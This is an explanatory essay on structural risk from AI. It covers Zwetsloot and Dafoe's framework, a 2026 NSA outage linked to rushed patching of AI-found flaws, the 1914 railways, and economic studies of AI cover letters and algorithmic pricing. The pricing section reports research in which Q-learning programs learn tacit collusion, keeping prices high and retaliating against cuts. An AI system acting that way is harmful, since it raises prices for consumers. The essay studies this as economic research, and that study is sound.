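# Structural risks from AI: how harm arises from changed environments, beyond accidents and misuse

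## What are accident, misuse and structural risks?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance of harm that arises from the way AI changes people's environment and incentives, or from the way that environment shapes AI. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes it from two categories that most analysts were already using. Accident risk is the chance of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Misuse risk is the chance of harm from people who use AI unethically, especially with malicious intent, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election or fitting a self-guiding drone with explosives.

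Analysts still sort risks in roughly this way, though the labels vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and "systemic risks", which emerge once AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems. "Systemic risk" also has several official meanings, most of which concern harm that spreads through a whole system, so it is not a safe synonym for "structural risk". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on artificial general intelligence, keeps the word "structural" and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It uses the word only for harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough that people would, in principle, have plenty of time to counteract them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not include this condition about time.

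### One outage, three descriptions

On 17 November 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified communications during what it said was routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported further background in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and an alert in October had set off an urgent round of patching (installing fixes for such flaws). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News gave the same explanation in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, attributing it to several other sources as well.

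Treating the outage as an accident means looking for the part that failed. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, described that week's outages this way to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. He said the AI finds a flaw in seconds but may not know what else will break when someone fixes it, while the person who approves the fix sees a recommendation and not the systems it affects. On this view, the remedy would be a better tool and a more careful approver. But the outage fits the definition of accident risk only loosely, because the AI that helped find the PHP flaws seems to have done just what its users wanted.

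Someone who treats the outages as misuse looks for an attacker. The homeland security secretary, the FBI's deputy director and Clayton all told a House committee that they had no evidence of one, according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026). Even so, banks and agencies patch in a hurry because they know that attackers have similar AI tools, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

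The structural description starts with that hurry. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by a single AI model, Anthropic's Mythos. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and because attackers can exploit any flaw that becomes known. AI had changed the conditions these people worked in, so networks might go down more often than before even if the engineers were competent, the tool was accurate and no one attacked that day.

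It is less clear how much of that week's trouble fits this description. Within days of the NSA's failure, outages also hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Clayton called them unrelated. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia congressman, answered that they were no coincidence, since everyone was "frantically patching systems". They could both be right, because the outages may have had separate triggers but a shared underlying cause. The evidence for that shared cause is uneven. The head of US intelligence made a public statement about the NSA, while the evidence for the banks comes from a senator's spokesperson and anonymous accounts of private talks with Congress. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, and traced it to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer.

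### Some terms

An agent is a person, organisation, state or AI system that makes choices. Structure is the incentives, rules, capabilities and relations that several agents face together and none of them sets alone. The NSA's engineers and the hackers they worry about are agents. The speed at which AI finds new flaws is part of the structure, since no single engineer, agency or hacker can choose it.

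The last cause of a harm, or proximate cause, is the act or failure that comes immediately before it. At the NSA, on Clayton's account, that was the patch. In this debate, "final cause" also means the last cause in a chain, which can mislead readers of Aristotle, who used the phrase for a thing's purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead write of the "last step in a causal chain".

In the counterfactual test, an analyst checks whether a harm depended on one agent by asking whether it would still have been about as likely if that agent had behaved differently. For example, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws, from $500 for a minor one up to $10,000 for a critical one. After chatbots made plausible reports easy to write, the maintainers received a flood of worthless ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that the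 share of reports describing a real flaw had dropped from one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to the programmers' news site LWN. He suspected that people were sending them for the money. If he was right, persuading any one of them to stop would have saved the maintainers almost no time, but ending the payments might have saved them a good deal.

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and machines whose behaviour depends on one another. In patching, for example, a scanner lists flaws, a manager sets a deadline, an engineer approves a fix, and a server may or may not restart. When Forlini tried to divide responsibility for the outages between human and AI, she ended up asking how these parts fit together, including whether the AI had overstated the danger, whether it had recommended changes in bulk that a person then approved without proper checks, and whether managers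 were pushing their teams to go too fast.

Systems like this often contain feedback loops, chains of effects that return to their starting point. A reinforcing loop strengthens the first change. As Grantham-Philips and colleagues noted, Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using language models to take apart security patches and find the flaws they fixed. Each new patch can therefore help attackers against anyone who has not yet installed it. This adds to the pressure to find and patch flaws quickly, which produces more patches. Steinhauer hopes for a balancing loop, which weakens the first change, because every repair to the underlying software should leave fewer flaws to find, and the rush should then peak and die down. Shah sees a failure of implementation, but Steinhauer sees a phase that companies have to go through while they secure their software. He compares it to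 closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

An equilibrium is a situation in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. If every company patches immediately and every attacker goes after whoever patches late, a company that slows down to test its patches becomes a target. An attacker who leaves the late patchers alone gives up the easiest victims. So everyone carries on, even if every company would prefer that they all slow down.

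A system is nonlinear when its effects are not proportional to their causes. Suppose a team can test 200 fixes a month (the capacity is invented). If the number arriving each month rises about eightfold, from 170 to 1,400, the number that go in late or untested rises from zero to 1,200.

### Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and they feared the plans would address too few problems with too few remedies. They grant that work on misuse and accidents had been useful. Concern about misuse had prompted discussion of whether to review AI research before publication. Concern about accidents had led engineers to try to make systems more interpretable, so that people can partly understand what an algorithm is doing, and more robust, so that an error or unfamiliar circumstance does not cause a catastrophe.

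They argue that analysts who think only in terms of accidents and misuse tend to focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system behaved in unintended ways. Policymakers then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. The chain of causes is often much longer, they say, and offers many more places to intervene. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, which worked as intended and which, on one disputed reading, helped cause the First World War.

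They therefore want analysts to ask what a technology does to the situation around it, and they offer some questions by way of example:

- Does it make defensive actions harder to tell from offensive ones, so that nobody can be sure which rivals are aggressive?
- Does it create capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, which could easily spread?
- Does it make people less sure of the facts, or more apt to misread one another?
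- Does it bring new trade-offs, for instance by letting someone profit at the public's expense, or by making a system perform better if it is less safe?
- Does it make a competition look more like one in which the winner takes everything?

For AI that finds software flaws, the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. Attackers and defenders can use the same tools, and every organisation that runs vulnerable software now has to weigh the risk of a botched patch against the risk of a break-in.

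An analyst of misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access. An analyst of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would hardly affect the level of risk, just as the steepness of a slope may matter more to an avalanche than whatever set it off. They support this assumption with examples rather than measurements, and much of their argument depends on how common such situations are.

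The argument then considers two directions of influence, beginning with AI's effect on structure, which could cause harm without an accident or any obvious misuse. AI could put pressure on decision-makers, even competent and well-meaning ones, to make costly or risky choices. The fullest example is nuclear deterrence, where better tracking of missiles and submarines might tempt even a defensive state to strike early. The authors expect something similar in computer networks if AI helps attackers more than defenders. States would then have more reason to break into each other's systems before a crisis, and to escalate quickly once one begins. In the economic examples, markets may become monopolistic if AI gives large companies increasing returns to scale, workers may lose jobs if AI makes it more attractive to replace labour with capital, and privacy may erode if AI makes personal data easier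 to collect, distribute and sell.

Structure also affects AI, and some of the resulting harms look at first like plain accidents. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, engineers had switched off its emergency brake under pressure from inside and outside the company, though commentators blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such pressures, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries, no authority exists to do this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed.

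The two directions can form a loop. AI speeds up the search for flaws, and the faster search gives every organisation a reason to adopt more AI, which speeds up the search further.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe make two recommendations. The first is to bring historians and social scientists into AI policy, because many of them spend their careers studying how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. The second is to work on shared norms and institutions, since an agent acting alone can do little about incentives that constrain everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not think this will be easy, because the parties would have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, and they would need technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. They cite as precedents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol,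 which protects the ozone layer.

### Where the idea comes from

Dafoe had already worked on the older debate over technological determinism. Determinists, roughly, hold that technology develops with its own momentum and shapes society as it does. Their opponents, the constructivists, stress how people and institutions shape technology. Scholars mostly use the term "determinism" to dismiss claims they dislike, but Dafoe tried to rescue it in a 2015 paper. He argued that both sides could be right, depending above all on the scale of the analysis. An engineer in a design meeting has real choices, but there may be fewer over decades and across many countries.

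He also proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition holds technology and society to certain paths. A state or company that refuses a useful technology tends to lose ground to those that accept it, so the technology may spread whether or not most people want it. The competitors who worried Uber's engineers and the adversaries in Work's remark exert the same kind of pressure.

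Social scientists have argued for generations about how far events are explained by people's own choices ("agency") and how far by the conditions under which they choose ("structure"). Few now think that either explanation is enough on its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this contrast to distinguish their structural view from the accident and misuse views, both of which they place on the side of agency.

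### What the argument does not claim

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean the structural view to "complement" the accident and misuse views, and they allow that someone acting maliciously can also cause an escalating crisis or a loss of privacy. They mostly call it a "perspective", which leaves room for the later dispute over whether structural risk is a separate category. They say that historians still debate the role of the railways and that it "remains to be seen" how plausible the nuclear scenario is. They add that structural changes can bring benefits as well as harm, but they do not develop the point.

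The claim about counterfactuals is also limited to "many situations". If one man with a grudge and an armed drone is the whole threat, the police can remove it by arresting him.

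## Would the harm have happened without that person or machine?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe base their case for a structural view on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. They never lay the argument out step by step, but it goes roughly like this:

1. In many situations several agents could each bring about the same harm, and if one of them holds back, another probably will not.
2. In those situations, a change in one agent's behaviour leaves the risk about where it was.
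3. The risk does depend on conditions that all the agents share.
4. People can change some of those conditions.

Anyone who wants to reduce the risk in those situations should therefore look at the shared conditions, not only at the agent who acted last.

The argument rests on an easily overlooked premise that people can change the conditions. Even if no single agent makes much difference, it does not follow that anything else would. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison with an avalanche, the shared condition is the steepness of the slope, which nobody can change. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a colleague, refers instead to the steepness of hiking trails. Many hikers could set off the avalanche, and stopping all of them would probably be very hard, but a park authority can move a path.

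### Ten people on a slope

Suppose that ten actors each have a 10% chance every year of setting off some harm, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does so is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the yearly risk is 65%. With n actors who each have a chance p, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here is how it responds to various changes:

| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
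| None | 65% |
| One actor leaves | 61% |
| One actor leaves and someone similar steps in | 65% |
| Five actors leave | 41% |
| Everyone's chance falls by half, to 5% | 40% |

With only one actor, the risk would have been 10%, and that actor's departure would have ended it. With two actors, the departure of one would have reduced the risk from 19% to 10%. So the argument depends on how many substitutes there are and how readily they step in.

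Comparing the second row with the last is a little unfair, because halving everyone's chance is a much bigger change than removing one person. Removing five people works almost as well. The arithmetic shows only that measures aimed at individuals have to reach a lot of them, which may take little effort or a lot. It does not show that structural measures achieve more for the same effort. The two kinds of measure are also not always easy to tell apart. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count punishment as a measure aimed at the last step, but a punishment that deters will lower the chance for everyone who hears of it, much as a warning sign at the start of the trail would.

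Real agents are seldom independent. Suppose instead that the snow is loose in one year out of ten, and that any hiker would cause an avalanche in that year but none could in the other nine. A hiker alone on the mountain would still have a 10% chance of causing an avalanche, but the total risk from ten hikers would also be only 10%, and sending nine of them home would not reduce it. A shared condition can thus lower the total risk while making each individual matter less. Companies that use the same tools and face the same deadlines are probably somewhere between these two cases.

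An analyst also has to decide what counts as "the harm". If the hiker who would have set off an avalanche on Monday stays in bed, and another sets one off on Thursday, there has still been an avalanche that week. The people who were on the slope on Monday will nevertheless be glad of the difference. A delay of three days or three months may also give someone time to close the path. (Whether a hiker who made no difference is to blame is yet another question.)

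### Explaining things by the situation

Philosophers of social science have long argued over when to explain an event by the situation and when by the people in it. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) takes up a standard example from Alan Garfinkel's 1981 book *Forms of Explanation*. A teacher with 50 students decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes a thoughtful and original exam and gets the A. She got it because her exam was the best. That it was thoughtful and original doesn't quite explain the A, because if ten students had written exams like that, nine of them would still not have gotten an A.

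Garfinkel treats an explanation as the answer to a question, and every question as having a set of alternatives, or "contrast space". One can ask why Mary got an A rather than a B, or why she got the A rather than Bob. Her teacher grades 50 students on a curve that allows only one A. If the teacher graded each student separately, with three possible grades, the class could end up with any of 3⁵⁰ sets of results. The curve allows only about one in 230 million of these. Mary's work explains why the A went to her, but any explanation of why the class has only one A has to mention the curve. If Mary had missed the exam, Bob or Susan would have got the A.

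In another of his examples, a fox eats a rabbit. We could explain the death by saying that the rabbit strayed too close to a particular fox, or that there were many foxes in the area. A rabbit that avoided the first fox would quite likely have met another, so the number of foxes is the better explanation for someone who wants to save rabbits. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know why this rabbit died and its sister did not.

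Haslanger thinks explanations like these are often better because they are more stable. Suppose she stuffs a treat into a ball and throws it for her dog, and the ball rolls into a gully. One could trace the treat's path through the air, but it is simpler to say that the treat was in the ball. That would still explain where the treat ended up if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger. It also shows that she could have kept the treat out of the gully by catching the ball. The counterfactual test checks for this kind of stability.

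Haslanger's main human example, adapted from Susan Okin and Ann Cudd, is a couple, Larry and Lisa, who are equally talented and experienced and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it is reasonable for Lisa to be the one who gives up work. Larry's earning power grows, and employers who see many such couples expect women to be less committed, so they pay less for the jobs that women usually do. This maintains the wage gap for the next couple. Haslanger does not deny that Lisa makes a free and rational choice. But a woman with a quite different childhood and temperament would tend to make the same choice in her place, and if Lisa alone had kept her job, the gap would have been about as wide.

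Haslanger also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A triggering cause makes something happen at a particular time, while a structuring cause makes that thing happen rather than something else. When the Queen enters a room, Clyde stands up. Her entrance explains why he stands at that moment, and the rules of etiquette explain why he stands rather than claps. Both explanations can be correct because they explain different things. In the NSA's outage, the patch may have been the triggering cause and the large number of newly discovered flaws a structuring cause.

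*Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) describes Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's "program model", a different account of how a structural factor can explain an event. One of their examples is a sealed glass of water that cracks as the water boils. Particular molecules broke the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecules would, and if those had missed, others would have hit. In this sense the boiling "programs" for the crack without itself striking the glass. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) uses this sort of reasoning against the common assumption, which it finds in Jon Elster's work, that a more detailed explanation is always better. In the glass example, a complete list of the molecules involved would not help anyone prevent another crack.

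### "But structures are just people"

Methodological individualists hold that social scientists should ultimately explain events by facts about individuals and how they interact. They object to the avalanche analogy because a slope is not made up of hikers, whereas a market or an arms race is made up of what people do and would disappear if they all did something else. They think it is clearer to say that people pushed one another into acting as they did than to say that the structure pushed them.

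Jackson and Pettit, who have some sympathy with individualism, say the worry is about mechanism. Haslanger quotes their remark that it is unclear how structural factors are supposed to affect people except by "coming into their consciousness". If that is the only way, the explanation seems to be psychological after all.

Someone who takes the structural view can accept a good deal of this. Individual people decided to send every one of the worthless bug reports that flooded curl, for example. But people's actions may matter a great deal together even if each person's matter very little. Most individualists also allow explanations that refer to interactions, which include most of game theory and so the equilibrium in which every company patches at once because the others do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe need to claim only that changing one agent would make little difference, not that structures are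 anything over and above people.

Haslanger also says that some of the constraints are material. Nobody can make idli, a steamed cake from South India, without an idli steamer, and if none are available locally, a change of attitude will not help. She holds that a structure includes material things like this as well as shared meanings, and that it limits the options people choose from rather than triggering their choices. Ross, a philosopher of science who builds on Haslanger's account, describes social structure as a causal constraint.

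These philosophers disagree on the details. Haslanger finds Jackson and Pettit's program explanations inadequate, and Thalos (1998), in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations*, argues that they do not treat the underlying metaphysical problem in any importantly new way. One can use the counterfactual test without settling that dispute, but the individualist is right to demand a mechanism. Anyone who says "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" ought to be able to say who, how soon and why, because the claim is so convenient to believe. For the railways of 1914, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example, historians have enough of the telegrams and memoranda to try to answer those questions.

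### The railways of 1914

Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought the First World War had been "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Barbara Tuchman also wrote that the heads of state had tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

The scale of the operation makes this easy to believe. According to Ham's *War by train timetable*, German planners calculated that they would need 20,800 trains to mobilise about two million men and 118,000 horses. Germany's war plan assumed that its army could assemble faster than Russia's and defeat France before facing the Russians at full strength. Once Russia began to prepare, each day Germany waited made the plan less likely to work. If Taylor and Tuchman are right, a different chancellor in Berlin or a different tsar would have faced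 the same pressure and would probably have done much the same.

Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, disagree about how much of this to believe. Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote the main essay, thinks it is "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short a political process that would normally have led to an agreement. But he warns against taking this argument too far, because the governments had become interested in a settlement only when military preparations made the danger of war seem real. On 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, and at three o'clock the next morning he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution. The preparations that frightened him into diplomacy also gave his generals a reason to strike soon. Trachtenberg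 does not think anyone could have known in advance which effect would prevail, and he says that events could easily have turned out differently.

Trachtenberg also finds decisions that the timetables did not dictate. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government agreed on measures that would speed up a later mobilisation. Because it tried to keep them secret, he infers that it knew they were risky. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. The historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey could have made a decisive difference by acting six or seven days earlier.

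General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section, wrote in 1923 that war could have been avoided at the time if men like Milyutin and Obruchev had been in charge of the Russian military. He also wrote that after the decisions of 24 July the war was "already a decided thing". Trachtenberg thinks the second remark may be too extreme, and Dobrorolsky had his own part in the events to explain. But the two remarks are compatible, since who was in charge may have mattered very much before 24 July and much less afterwards.

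Two other contributors to the debate attribute the war more to a single government, Germany's. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. He says France and Russia mobilised only because they thought war was coming within days, so the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker also thinks that only the German elite looked for an excuse to strike first. If they are right, a different government in Berlin might well have avoided war that summer.

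Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, gives the railways another role in the arms race. He finds that new technology was fairly peripheral to the race on land. Equipment probably took up less than a quarter of the continental powers' army budgets, and they competed mainly in trained men and readiness. But in 1913 France and Russia made a railway agreement that would have allowed Russia, by 1917–18, to move its mobilised divisions to their deployment zone up to 30% faster. Germany's generals thought that their army was in a relatively strong position in 1914 and that the balance was shifting against them. On this account, Russia's planned lines may have contributed as much to the war as the timetables for the existing ones.

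Stevenson concludes that the arms race and the shifting balance were a "necessary precondition" for the war and critical to its timing, but not enough to explain it. He supports this by comparing 1914 with earlier decades. Russia accepted Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1908–09 largely because its forces were in no condition to risk a European war, but by 1914 it felt able to take that risk. An arms race between 1887 and 1893 had many of the same features as the later one, yet it ended in a fairly stable balance.

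Railways may not even have favoured whoever attacked first. Van Evera (1984) counts them among the inventions that gave defenders a large and growing advantage, at a time when Europeans increasingly believed the opposite. If so, part of the pressure on leaders came from a shared mistake about the technology, and they could in principle have corrected that mistake without changing the railways.

The idea that timetables left the statesmen no choice does not hold up well against this evidence. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, makes the more modest claim that railways increased the pace of international competition even if they did not lead directly to war. That seems easier to defend, and it is closer to the view of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who call the railways only "a contributing factor". It may not settle the question, however. According to 1914-1918-online's *The historiography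 of the origins of the First World War*, historians have moved back and forth for more than a century between long-term conditions and the decisions of those last weeks, and no consensus has lasted long.

### When one agent does matter

The war also differed from an avalanche in that it required several governments to press on, whereas one careless hiker is enough to bring down the snow. Suppose there are three governments, each with an independent 80% chance of pressing on, and war breaks out only if all three do. The risk of war is then 51%, and any one government can reduce it to zero by holding back, because no other can take its place. Anyone applying the counterfactual test to a race or a crisis therefore needs to know first how many of the agents must take part for the harm to occur.

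Germany was in something like this position in July 1914. Even Austria-Hungary's hawkish chief of staff admitted that a European war would be a desperate gamble, and Stevenson says Austria could contemplate one only if Germany endorsed it, which Germany did. In *The illusion of limited war*, Jarausch (2012) calls this Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's "calculated risk", a description that makes his own judgement an important part of the explanation.

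An agent can also matter because it contributes far more of the risk than anyone else. If one actor has a 50% chance of setting off a harm and nine others have a 1% chance each, the total chance of harm is 54%. Without the first actor, it is 9%. The only company able to build some dangerous system is in this position while its lead lasts. If Anthropic had not built Mythos, for instance, the flaws that Bank of America's contractors were patching might have stayed hidden until another developer's model found them. How much difference that would have made depends on how far behind the other developers were and what the banks would have done with the extra time.

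Other agents matter because they can change the conditions. The 50 students in Garfinkel's example can't change the curve, but the teacher invented it and could drop it. So whether something counts as structure depends on whose choices one is considering. Likewise, curl's payments for bug reports were part of the structure for the people reporting bugs, but not for the maintainers.

Agents can also make the conditions worse. In his introduction to the debate on 1914, Robert Jervis describes explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to new students. In this game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Occasionally a student asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" Jervis thinks this is a good question. One government can change the situation that the others face, and a historian who looks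 only at what happened afterwards will get a distorted picture.

Stevenson thinks the pre-war arms race on land most likely started with Russia's reorganisation of its army in 1910. Russian planners wanted an army that could operate more efficiently in any direction, and they even moved some of its peacetime strength back from the western border. But people in Berlin and Vienna noticed that Russia would be able to mobilise faster.

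## Can AI do harm when nothing breaks and nobody means harm?

Economists have measured two clearer cases of harm without malice than the crisis of 1914, when some of the people involved may have wanted a war. On Freelancer.com, where programmers and other freelancers bid for small jobs, applicants began to use AI to write their cover letters. Owners of German petrol stations apparently began to use AI to set their prices. As far as anyone can tell, the software worked as intended in both cases, and most of the people who used it were only trying to find work or run a profitable business.

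### What a cover letter used to show

A cover letter can show an employer that the applicant took the trouble to write it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that effort like this can act as a signal only if it is easier for people who have the quality the employer is looking for.

Suppose a letter tailored to the job improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth 20 minutes of effort (the numbers are invented). A good programmer quickly sees what the job involves and writes the letter in 10 minutes, while a weak one needs 40.

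| | Good programmer | Weak programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a tailored letter | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost of writing it | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Net gain | 10 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Net gain when AI writes it for nothing | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

Without AI, the good programmer writes the letter and the weak one sends something generic, so the employer can tell them apart. This works only because the letter takes the weak programmer longer to write. If it took everyone 10 minutes, both would write it, and if it took everyone 40 minutes, neither would. In either case, the employer could not tell them apart.

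With a free writing tool, both applicants send a tailored letter, so the letters no longer distinguish them. An employer who notices this will stop giving letters much weight, and writing one will no longer be worth 20 minutes of anyone's time. The good programmer can't solve the problem by writing her own letter, because the employer can't tell it from a generated one.

### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

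Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether letters had worked like this. They used internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The records cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from about 212,000 people. Galdin and Silbert compared applications sent before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with those sent after it.

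To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, they had a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details, avoided boilerplate and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general signs of quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. If a proposal differed by less than 4% from another by the same person, they treated it as copied and set its tailoring scores to zero. In a small sample they checked by hand, the model disagreed with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other.

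Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less. Higher scores went with more time spent on the application, and people who spent more time were more likely to complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT, the premium employers would pay for a high score fell sharply, and the scores no longer predicted who would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less effort.

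Galdin and Silbert's most striking figures come from a simulation. They fitted a mathematical model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hire programmers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed either change. In the model, better programmers tend to need higher pay to accept a job, so they lose out when applicants can compete only on price and on what their profiles show. The profiles help little because ratings and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

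Even in the simulation, the total loss is small. Average wages fall by 5% and the number of hires by 1.5%. Workers as a group lose about 4% of their surplus (what they gain from the market after their costs), while employers gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for weaker programmers. Total surplus falls by 1%. The main harm is to good programmers, who lose work to weaker ones.

The simulation also assumes that letters become useless and nothing replaces them, but the real market may not have changed that much. If employers had started relying on price instead, one might expect the cheapest bidder to win more often after ChatGPT. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the cheapest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% after. This is only a rough check, because the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so the cheapest bidder had more rivals.

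On 19 April 2023, the site launched its own writing tool, which let members on the more expensive plans produce a tailored letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. After the launch, letters became more tailored, most of all among people who had previously tailored them least. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback (an employer's invitation to talk privately) fell by 52%, starting in the first month.

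It also fell for letters that people had written without the tool. Applicants who wrote their own letters benefited less from the effort because other applicants were using the tool. This is probably the clearest sign in either study of a structural change rather than a change in one person's behavior.

As employers adapted, the correlation between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall interviewing, hiring, job completion, asking prices or wages had changed. They call this result preliminary because it covers only the five months after the launch.

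Both studies found that letters lost much of their value as a signal. Their findings about the consequences may be closer than they seem. A 1.5% fall in hiring would be easy to miss, and the total could stay the same while different people got the jobs. But the simulated fall in wages did not show up, and if employers had begun to hire many more weak programmers, more jobs would probably have gone unfinished. Perhaps employers relied on reputation scores for some of the information letters used to give them. That would be hard on newcomers, who have no reputation yet, a possibility Cui and colleagues also raise. So there is good evidence that AI damaged a useful signal, but not much evidence so far that it made hiring worse overall.

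Nor has effort entirely stopped paying. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no change. But when the same worker spent longer than usual on editing, by one standard deviation, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. (People may also edit more when they already have a good chance.)

### How software can keep prices high without an agreement

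Two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if both charged a high price. But each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other, so competition normally pushes prices down. Sellers in a cartel prevent this by agreeing to keep prices high. Sellers can sometimes keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects the others to respond to any price cut with their own. Economists call this tacit collusion.

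Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, investigated whether simple learning programs would arrive at it on their own. They used a method called Q-learning. Each program has a table with a row for every situation it might face, which here means the prices that the sellers charged recently, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the present and future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After every round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

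new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much one round changes the estimate, and δ, which is less than 1, sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest Q and occasionally tries a random price.

This formula has no term for cooperation, and the programs could not communicate. But if the rival usually responds to a price cut with a cut of its own, the table's estimate for cutting goes down. In the simulations, the programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge and well above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other retaliated for a limited time, and then both gradually went back to the high price. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

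*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports a later experiment in a four-seller version of the same simulated market, which illustrates why retaliation works. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller who drops to 1.50 while the others stay put earns 0.34. If everyone then falls back to the competitive price of 1.33, each earns only 0.08. The seller who cuts gains an extra 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every round of retaliation, so two such rounds make the cut a mistake for a patient seller. Software can also respond to a cut faster, which reduces the gain from cutting.

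High prices alone do not prove that pricing programs have learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues note that in earlier simulations, programs with no memory of past prices also charged too much, probably because they had failed to learn the best strategy. Other economists have since argued that some apparently collusive results come from programs that experimented too little. Calvano and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that their programs retaliated when a rival cut its price, but they concede that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy.

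### Petrol stations in Germany

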